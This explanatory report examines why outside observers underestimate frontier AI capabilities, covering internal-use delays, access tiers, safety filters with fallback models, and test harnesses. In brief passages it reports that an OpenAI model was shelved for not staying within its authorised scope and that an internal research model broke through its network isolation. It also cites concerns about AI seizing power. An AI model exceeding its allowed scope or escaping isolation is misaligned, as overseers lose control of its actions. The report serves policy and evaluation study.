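# Why outside observers underestimate frontier AI capabilities, and how pre-release access and third-party testing can narrow the gap

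## Who can see what a frontier model can do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. Nearly all of today's frontier models are large language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and operate other programs. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the strongest ones. Such a company can run its model from early in training, without restrictions and with as much computing power as it chooses to use. Outsiders get access later and with more restrictions, and they never get access to some models. The capability gap is the difference between what a developer's strongest internal model can do and what an outside observer believes frontier models can do.

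Outside observers differ widely in their access to frontier models. Some evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR, test models under agreements with the developer. Government institutes do similar work and can also use national security information. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Selected customers receive some models before the public does, and others that are not released to the public. Ordinary users get the publicly released version, and academics without a contract usually work with the same one.

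### Capability and its measurement

A model's capability is what it can do when someone runs it well, as distinct from what it tends to do. A pianist who can play a difficult sonata still has that capability on evenings when she plays only pop songs. An evaluation is a structured test of capability in some domain. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses "evaluation" in this sense in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

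Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability. Methods include better prompts, a larger computing budget, repeated attempts and further training, and a model tested without them may score below what it can do. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the institute's first year, lists several such methods and says that the institute's testers still had a long way to go before they could claim to get as much from a model as a well-motivated user could.

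Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account limits that stop users from reaching some of a model's capabilities. Developers therefore give some testers a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the refusal training, so that testers don't mistake refusals for inability. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps during a test. The same model can produce better work with these than without them. A test score depends on both the model and the setup around it, so either can cause a low score.

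### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is unusually well documented. Most of what follows comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, usually published at release.

During training, a developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints. The people who test them are mostly the developer's own staff. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a benchmark may not be informative on early checkpoints, before fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to its tasks. Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risk on several checkpoints and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score for each test. Other tests, in which specialists probed the model by hand and biologists attempted tasks with its help, took longer,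 so Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint for them. Its results therefore describe more than one version of the model.

Anthropic next deployed the model internally. Early signs in training had suggested very strong general capabilities, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before widespread staff use, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems. An early version went into internal use on February 24. Staff could then judge the model on their daily work as well as on tests. In a survey, technical employees estimated their productivity with it at around four times what it would be with no AI (the geometric mean of widely varying answers). Outsiders cannot collect this kind of evidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Mythos Preview was available inside the company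 for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, and describes weeks or months of internal use as normal at frontier companies.

Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its release, overlapped with this period. Anthropic gave the model to several external groups, including government organisations, to test in areas such as cyberattack and loss of control. METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested it. UK AISI also had early access, and Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reports that the institute found the model succeeded in 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete at all before April 2025.

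Outside testers had early access but limited running time. In one test, an early snapshot worked on an unpublished machine-learning problem and rediscovered four of its five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to get that far. Because such tasks take many hours to run and the testers were short of time, Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound.

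A contracted evaluator may see more of a model than a customer does but be less free to talk about it. The terms vary by contract. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw step-by-step reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

On April 7, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, through Project Glasswing. Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase were in the first group. These partners could try the model on their own code, and Anthropic chose not to block their exchanges when its cyber-misuse detectors fired, although it planned to block prohibited uses in general-release models with strong cyber skills. Governments can also influence who gets this kind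 of access. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it began with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and told the government who they were.

Mythos Preview did not go on to general release, the stage at which ordinary users and most academics can test a model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, pointed out that the public still could not run it four months after its first internal use. Anthropic later released another model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while a few trusted partners got the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. A biologist using Fable 5 and a partner using Mythos 5 could report quite different abilities, and both could be right about the version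 they tested.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 followed a similar split. OpenAI gave it first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers due to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The cyber results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), including a perfect score on a benchmark for writing exploits, come from a privileged access tier. An academic who tried to reproduce them on an ordinary account would be testing a different configuration.

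In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. They expect these products to reveal less about what frontier models can do, partly because developers may keep dangerous systems in-house, reserve versions with fewer guardrails for certain customers, or withhold details that would help criminals.

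A new tool, a longer memory or a better harness built by someone else can also make a model more capable after release. The AI Security Institute therefore argues for testing models again after each such change.

### Why the gap matters

The gap matters a good deal to anyone who has to judge a release decision, though it hardly matters to someone choosing an office assistant, who will use only the released product. Developers make release decisions partly by comparing measured capabilities with thresholds they set in advance. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that could compress two years of research progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In reaching this conclusion, it relied most on its staff's experience of using the model at work. The company concedes that the basis for this judgement is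 hard to make clear to others, and outsiders who have only test scores can neither confirm nor dispute it.

Defenders against misuse need to know what capabilities attackers will soon have. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) estimated that comparable models from other companies were six to 18 months away. A bank that sets its repair schedule by the best public model is therefore preparing for less capable attackers than it will soon face.

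The law has a related difficulty, because it can attach duties only to capabilities that somebody has established. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, quoted in Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if, among other routes, evaluation shows "high impact capabilities". A test that understates a model's capabilities may leave it outside this category. Rules that name a specific model can also fail to cover a stronger one. After the US government placed export controls on Mythos 5, the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* objected that a developer's foreign employees could still freely use a hypothetical, stronger "Mythos 5.5" about which the government knew little.

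Public debate responds to the release of information, which may come later than the capability itself. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* credits Mythos with moving the US administration from a light-touch approach towards federal screening of selected models before release, in a June 2 executive order. Anthropic had been using the model internally for six weeks before that debate could start, and it started because Anthropic chose to publish a system card for a model it was not selling generally. AI Futures Notes tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, but concedes that the case looks weaker to anyone mainly concerned about human misuse over the following weeks or months.

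### An accounting identity

The capability gap has several causes, and a simple piece of bookkeeping keeps them apart. Let C be the capability of the strongest internal model, A the capability of the strongest model that a given outsider may test, M what that outsider's test measures, and P the latest published result, all on one scale. Then

C − P = (C − A) + (A − M) + (M − P)

The identity is original to this report. It holds for any four numbers, so it is not evidence about the world. The first bracket depends on access, the second on testing, and the third on publication.

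As an example with invented numbers on an invented scale, suppose C is 160, A is 150, M is 138 and P is 132. The gap between C and P is 28 points. Ten of those points come from a newer model that the outsider is not allowed to use, 12 from a test that did not draw out everything the older model could do, and six from a result that has not been published yet. Requiring the outsider to publish immediately would remove the last six points and leave the other 22.

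Any of the brackets can be negative. C − A is negative if C refers to one developer and the outsider can test a stronger model from a rival. A − M is negative when a test overstates the model's ability. The AI Security Institute warns that this can happen if evaluators use the same tasks to tune their prompts and to score the result. M − P is negative when the published figure is higher than the outsider's own, perhaps because the developer used a better harness. Brackets of opposite sign can also cancel, so a published figure may be close to C despite two errors.

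The four quantities are hard to estimate with real numbers because they rarely share a scale. For example, Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That version includes private tests, so Anthropic warns against comparing its values with the public ones. P is also only a proxy for what people believe. A reader who extrapolates from past releases may guess closer to C, while someone who last tried a free chatbot a year ago may guess far below P.

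Nobody observes C directly, not even the developer. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Staff also overestimated the model in the first weeks of internal use, claiming that it had made major research contributions on its own. On inspection, these contributions proved smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. If a developer underestimates C, its knowledge lead over outsiders is smaller than C − P.

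Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, described a different gap in 2024. Its "evals gap" is the shortfall between the quality and number of evaluations that rigorous safety claims would require and those that exist. Apollo argues that evaluators have no principled way to say how hard they tried or to set an upper bound on what a model can do, so failing to find a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The International AI Safety Report 2025, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, uses "evaluation gap" in much the same way, to describe the immaturity of the methods. This shortfall affects developers as well as outsiders, and would remain even if everyone had the same access at the same time. Better evaluation science would bring M closer to A and improve the developer's own estimate of C, but it would not let outsiders test a model that the developer keeps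 to itself.

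## The delay between internal use and release

In the identity above, C − A is the capability that outsiders cannot measure because they have no access to the developer's newest model. Much of it comes from delay, since a company's staff start using a new model first and everyone else gets it weeks or months later, if at all. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) calls this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any model that a company uses on sensitive work such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can buy the same model. The narrower meaning fits C − A better, since outsiders can test any model that is on sale.

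### Known delays

Claude Mythos Preview is the case with the clearest dates. Its first internal use came 42 days before its release to partners, which is the basis for the "at least six weeks" given by Maheshwari and colleagues. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as other models that companies appear to have used internally before release.

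GPT-4 is an older example. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the release, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study based on 25 interviews.

Other cases have only rough dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and the delay depends on which one he meant. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) pointed out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and would not release it for months. The evidence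 for GPT-5.5 is thin. According to a report relayed by gentic.news, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to expect the model within "weeks". GPT-6 Astra existed by August 14, 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing its release.

| Model | Count starts | Count ends | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
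| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | Training, on Amodei's dating | General release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months, if he meant this version |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | Training, on Amodei's dating | General release, October 2024 | 6 to 9 months, if he meant this version |
| OpenAI's competition mathematics model | In existence by August 2025 | No date given | Months, as expected at the time |
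| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 24, 2026 | Release to partners, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | Altman's reported message to staff | General release, 2026 | "Weeks", as expected at the time |
| GPT-6 Astra | In existence by August 14, 2026 | Release to first customers, September 3, 2026 | At least 20 days |

These delays are measured from different events, so comparing them requires care. GPT-4's seven months start at the end of training, whereas the six weeks for Mythos Preview start when staff received an early version and end with a release to a small group. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company developed its Fable models to release Mythos-level capability more broadly. Even then, the public did not get that capability in cybersecurity, because Fable 5's filters pass such work to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found to be far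 behind Mythos 5 on skills such as exploit development.

### Models without a release date

Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2 on August 14, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and staff use it heavily for coding, generating data and long autonomous tasks. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains but never intends to release. The disclosure came in a risk report covering the period to July 15, so outsiders learned of the model about a month or more after Anthropic had built it.

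Model 2's lead depends on the measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) compared the published figures. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 is 1.5 points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may not have trained it in a wide range of general skills. Anthropic is less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

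OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision was about control, so outsiders can learn little from it about how capable the model is.

A developer can also publish a model's work without releasing the model. On October 6, 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a similar case at Anthropic, where a mathematician relied on a non-public research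 version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years.

When a company publishes a proof produced with an unreleased model, outsiders gain evidence of the model's capabilities without access to it. Mathematicians can check the proof themselves, and a correct proof of a hard theorem establishes a minimum for what the model and the people running it can do together. Outsiders still cannot tell from the proof how many attempts failed, how much computing power the company used or how much of the work a human did. They also cannot infer much about the model's ability in other fields, such as biology.

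Mills also spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. That many sources deserve some weight, but Mills does not name them, and "far more powerful" is too vague to establish the size of the gap.

### Converting months into capability

To convert a delay into a difference in capability, one needs a rate of progress. A common yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose time horizons double every D months. A delay of L months then contains L/D doublings, and the newest internal model's time horizon exceeds that of the newest released model by a factor of

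2^(L/D)

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do at roughly four months. At that rate, a six-week release delay means the best internal model can do tasks about 1.3 times as long as the best public model can. The ratio is about 1.7 for a three-month delay and 2.8 for six months. If the best public model can do tasks that take a person 10 hours, a six-month delay implies an internal model that can do tasks of about 28 hours, or most of a working week.

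Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been close to a straight line, so multiplying the yearly gain by the length of the release delay gives the number of points hidden from outside observers. Epoch AI estimates the recent pace at 14 to 15 points a year. At 15 points a year, a delay of L months hides 15 × L/12 points, so a six-month delay hides 7.5 points.

| Delay | Factor if D = 7 months | Factor if D = 4 months | Factor if D = 2 months | Index points at 15 a year |
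|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.75 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 | 7.5 |

The seven-month column uses the doubling time that AI Frontiers took from METR in August 2025. The two-month column is hypothetical and shows how faster progress increases the hidden capability when the delay stays the same. Halving the doubling time squares the hidden factor, so with a six-month delay, going from a four-month doubling time to a two-month one would raise the factor from 2.8 to 8. On the index, doubling the pace to 30 points a year would raise the hidden amount from 7.5 points to 15.

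All of these figures are calculations that depend on several assumptions. One is that internal models follow the trend researchers fitted to released ones. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend, so 1.3 is probably too low for that model. Another assumption is that the model does not change during the delay. Staff at first had an early version of Mythos Preview, and if training improved it further before April, part of the six weeks was spent developing the model rather than withholding it.

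The formula also treats progress as smooth, but progress arrives one model at a time. If a company finishes a new model every three months and releases each one after six weeks, then half the time outsiders can use its best model and the gap is zero. The other half of the time, they are one model behind, which is three months of progress. The gap averages six weeks, but an outsider who looks just before a release is three months behind.

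A company can also give its own staff more computing power than it sells to customers. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose what share of their computing power they devote to running internal models. If this share is high, the length of the delay before release understates the difference between what insiders and customers can get done.

A changing delay also distorts the trend that outsiders see. Public capability at time t is internal capability at time t − L, so if L grows, public capability advances more slowly than internal capability. If the delay grew from two months to six over a year, the public would see only eight months' worth of progress in those 12 months, or 10 points on the index instead of 15. An analyst working from release dates could mistake this change in release policy for a one-third slowdown in AI progress.

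### Why developers wait, and why they release

Safety work accounts for some of the delay. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, did not require the limit. OpenAI told Mills that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

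Safety work widens C − A only if it happens after internal use begins. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) that could block internal use. Such a test delays access for employees as well as customers. Pausing training also slows the growth of C. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal research model had broken through its network isolation. The company's strongest models did not improve during those 11 days, so the pause did not put outsiders further behind.

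Developers also have commercial reasons to wait. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 participants, 11 of them current or former researchers at frontier companies. Asked about models able to speed up AI research, 12 of the 25 argued that releasing such a model would help competitors. Apollo Research similarly argues that a company can use a strong model out of its rivals' sight to automate research talent, its scarcest resource. AI Frontiers cites a small-scale example that already exists, an internal coding assistant for Google's engineers that is trained on the company's proprietary data.

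Ten participants mentioned the cost of computing power. Chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Companies can also lack enough computing power for the release itself. gentic.news relayed a claim that OpenAI had cancelled Sora, its video generator, to free chips for launching and running GPT-5.5.

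Secrecy came up in six interviews. Rivals can train their own models on a released model's outputs, a technique called distillation. One participant expected companies to keep their largest models private and sell smaller ones distilled from them. Under that policy, outsiders would never see the large model's full capabilities by waiting for a release, because the version on sale would always be weaker.

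The main pressure to release models is money, which participants raised in 10 interviews. One startup founder thought secret models are less likely than people think, because AI companies need to raise perhaps $20 billion a year and must show investors growing revenue. Seven participants expected governments to intervene if a company kept such a model to itself, and one of them said the FBI would raid the company. Others thought customers in specialised fields would find uses that an AI company could not find alone, or that secrets would leak as staff changed jobs.

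Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. The sample was small, and the interviewers recruited it partly through personal networks. The counts show how often people raised an argument, not how strong it is. The financial argument for release is limited because a company needs to sell something good enough to bring in revenue, which need not be its best model. According to Mills, some people favour keeping frontier models inside the company and selling customers products built on them for business, science or mathematics.

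### Are the delays growing?

AI Frontiers expected the gap between internal and public capabilities to widen, because the better a model becomes at research, the more a company gains from keeping it to itself. Apollo Research thought that the most advanced systems might only ever be used inside the companies that developed them. Both predictions were made in 2025 and rest more on companies' incentives than on records of when models were first used internally and when they were released.

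A commenter on an AI forum had disputed the premise at the start of that year, citing the GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates given above. The commenter thought periods of internal use had so far been staying the same or getting shorter. GPT-4's seven months matched or exceeded most of the possible delays for Sonnet. The commenter accepted that the capability gap could grow even with constant delays if AI sped up its own development, which is the effect of a smaller D in the formula.

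The dates from 2026 mostly support the commenter, at least for models that companies did release. Six weeks for Mythos Preview and a reported "weeks" for GPT-5.5 are shorter than the delay for GPT-4, even allowing for the different starting points. But completed delays exclude models that are not yet released. Model 2, GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's mathematics model have no final delay yet, and theirs may be the longest. Statisticians call this problem censoring, and it makes the average delay look shorter than it is.

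It is harder to say whether companies now withhold more models than they used to. Anthropic describes exploratory versions as a standard part of its research, so earlier ones probably existed without outsiders knowing. The number of known cases may have risen partly because companies have begun to disclose them. Released models do not seem to take longer to come out than they did in 2023, but at least two companies now have stronger models with no release date.

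### The case against delaying release alone

AI Futures Notes doubts that delaying only the public release of a model makes everyone safer. The post describes a cycle in which a company uses a model for its own AI research, builds a stronger successor with it, and decides about public release only afterwards. By then the internal model has already influenced its successor. A check at release therefore comes too late for the risks that most concern the author, namely that an AI system or a small group of people takes power. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) similarly describes internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because it affects which public systems will exist and when.

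The author argues that the delay leaves society less informed. Legislators and businesses base their views on outdated models and have less time to react when a much stronger one appears. Researchers outside the company can't study the best models or use them for safety work. The author thinks that releasing a model only to selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release. The author tentatively recommends not delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. If a model is close to automating AI research, the author would prefer the company to release it publicly before using it in its own research.

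Supporters of delay reply that the wait is useful because security firms can use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. AI Frontiers calls this period an "adaptation buffer," and Anthropic's partners were using it in roughly this way with Mythos Preview. Precaution does not always look wise in hindsight, since OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model that proved harmless. But thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that the fear about GPT-2 was vague, whereas releasing Mythos Preview would have given anyone with a credit card previously unknown ways into nearly all major software.

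AI Futures Notes accepts part of this, and allows that keeping public models permanently well behind internal ones might be the best protection for defenders. But the author objects that such a policy would be expensive and hard to maintain, and that if it broke down, the public would face a large jump in capability with little preparation. The author thinks the biggest drawback of early release is that it helps rival developers, who could use the model for their own research or distil it. Safeguards that block frontier AI research might reduce this problem, and Anthropic has begun to try them.

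Much of the disagreement is about whether people need to use a model to understand it. Publishing information about a model can serve some of the purposes of releasing it, as the debate over the Mythos Preview system card showed. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. But published scores cover only what the developer thought to measure, and one benefit of full release, according to AI Futures Notes, is that it helps people find out what a model can really do. A bank deciding how quickly to repair its software could act on the developer's figures, but a researcher who suspects the figures are too low would need access to the model.

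## How test conditions change the measured result

Even when outside researchers get access to a developer's strongest model, the score they measure can fall well short of what the model can do, because it also depends on how they run the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a set of puzzle games in September 2026. On the same games and at the same reasoning setting, it scored 98.6 percent once the testers changed the software around it. The model version, computing budget and number of attempts can matter as much. Developers can choose all of these to suit their model, while outsiders often have to accept what the developer offers or what they can afford.

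### Safeguards and model versions

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's responses, and differ only in their safeguards. At launch, Anthropic relaxed only the life-science safeguards for vetted users of Mythos 5.1 and planned to relax the cybersecurity safeguards later. Anthropic's Enterprise plan also includes Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to look for flaws in code but does not let customers put their own test questions to the model.

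In Fable 5.1's cyber filter, a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When an exchange is blocked, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. The filter fired consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic left its results out of the system card. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials against a test version of the Firefox browser that lacked some of its usual defences. An academic who ran the same test from an ordinary account would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. The filter does let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, though not in compiled programs, so the academic could still measure some of its cyber ability from that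 account.

Outside testers had already faced this problem in June with Fable 5, whose filters covered certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). They had to decide how to score a question that the model never saw. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that flagged questions were refused when testers used the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. The tester could count the refusal as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically and recorded the switch only in a separate log entry.

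Vals AI, a company that runs AI benchmarks, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but 94th with 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures.

Some algebra shows why neither figure gives the model's capability. Let q be the share of questions that the filter stops, and a the model's accuracy on the questions that reach it. On the stopped questions, let b be the accuracy of the fallback model, and c the accuracy that the stronger model would have had. Then

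score with refusals as failures = (1 − q)a

score with fallback = (1 − q)a + qb

score without the filter = (1 − q)a + qc

Outsiders can measure the first two scores, which differ by qb, or 37.6 points on GPQA. They cannot measure c. If the stronger model would have beaten Opus 4.8 on the stopped questions, both public scores are too low.

Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. The filters lowered scores mainly in biology and cybersecurity, where outsiders have the most reason to look for dangerous capabilities.

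Testers can also drop the blocked tasks and score the rest. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6 percent of those where Opus 4.8 stepped in. This difference may not measure the filter's effect, because the filter does not pick tasks at random and the blocked tasks may have been harder. Some testers could not run their tests at all. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, would not expose its private questions on those terms.

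Changes to a model's filters can also affect its score. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it with a new cybersecurity filter that flagged more harmless coding requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8 percent on the company's software engineering test, about 10 points below its June result. Someone who compared only the two scores might think the model had become worse at programming.

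The problem shrank with Fable 5.1 but did not go away. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, or 79.03 percent if tasks that needed a fallback count as failures. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the model still refused many harmless biology tasks, sometimes well into an analysis. A late refusal also wastes computing the tester has already paid for.

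To find c, testers need a version of the model without these barriers. The developer has to provide a helpful-only model and switch off any filter outside the model that would still block its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that both steps are possible with black-box access, where evaluators see only a model's outputs. It adds that seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning helps evaluators tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real limit. Anthropic says its external evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Even a helpful-only model can score too low if it comes from an early checkpoint, as in the slower tests of Mythos Preview.

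### Faults during a test

Brundage and colleagues list problems that even testers with the right version can have with a developer's API. Companies introduce new reasoning settings without warning. Some bugs appear only after a benchmark has been running for hours, and requests to very large, slow models may time out. A company may update the model during a test, which invalidates the earlier results. When its servers are overloaded, it may also silently switch to a weaker model or to a quantised one, which stores its numbers less precisely to save computing power, and outsiders have few ways to detect this.

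Evaluators also complain of very low rate limits, which cap the number of requests they can send in a given period. A rate limit does not lower the expected score, but it can leave testers with too few results to be sure of it. If a model succeeds on a share p of tasks, the standard error of the measured share after n independent tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true success rate is 50 percent, the standard error of the measured rate is 2.5 percentage points with 400 tasks and 10 points with 25. A tester with 25 tasks could not reliably tell a model that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds two-thirds of the time.

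Silently substituting a weaker model does more harm on long tasks than on short questions. If the company sends a random share s of requests to the weaker model, a task that takes N requests runs entirely on the intended model with probability (1 − s)^N. With s = 1 percent and N = 100, that probability is only 37 percent. Overloads probably come in bursts, in which case substitution would affect fewer tasks but affect those more severely.

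### The harness

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) summarises 2024 work by METR on certain agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. METR showed that the setup used to elicit a model's abilities could affect results much more than the model version did. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, who found that the ranking of models on mathematical reasoning could change with the sampling settings, random seed, prompt format or even hardware.

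Evidence from 2026 shows that newer models are no less sensitive to test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

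OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the model's weak performance to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

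OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. With these changes, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI has an interest in finding that the test underrates its model, but ARC Prize later saw a similar effect in its own runs.

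For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize used two harnesses. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for a set of games that is not public, with costs to the nearest $1,000:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
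|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The well-known scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from different effort settings. When both harnesses are run at maximum effort, the choice of harness accounts for a 35.9-point difference. The better results also cost less. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent with reasoning switched off, far above its best score with the Standard harness.

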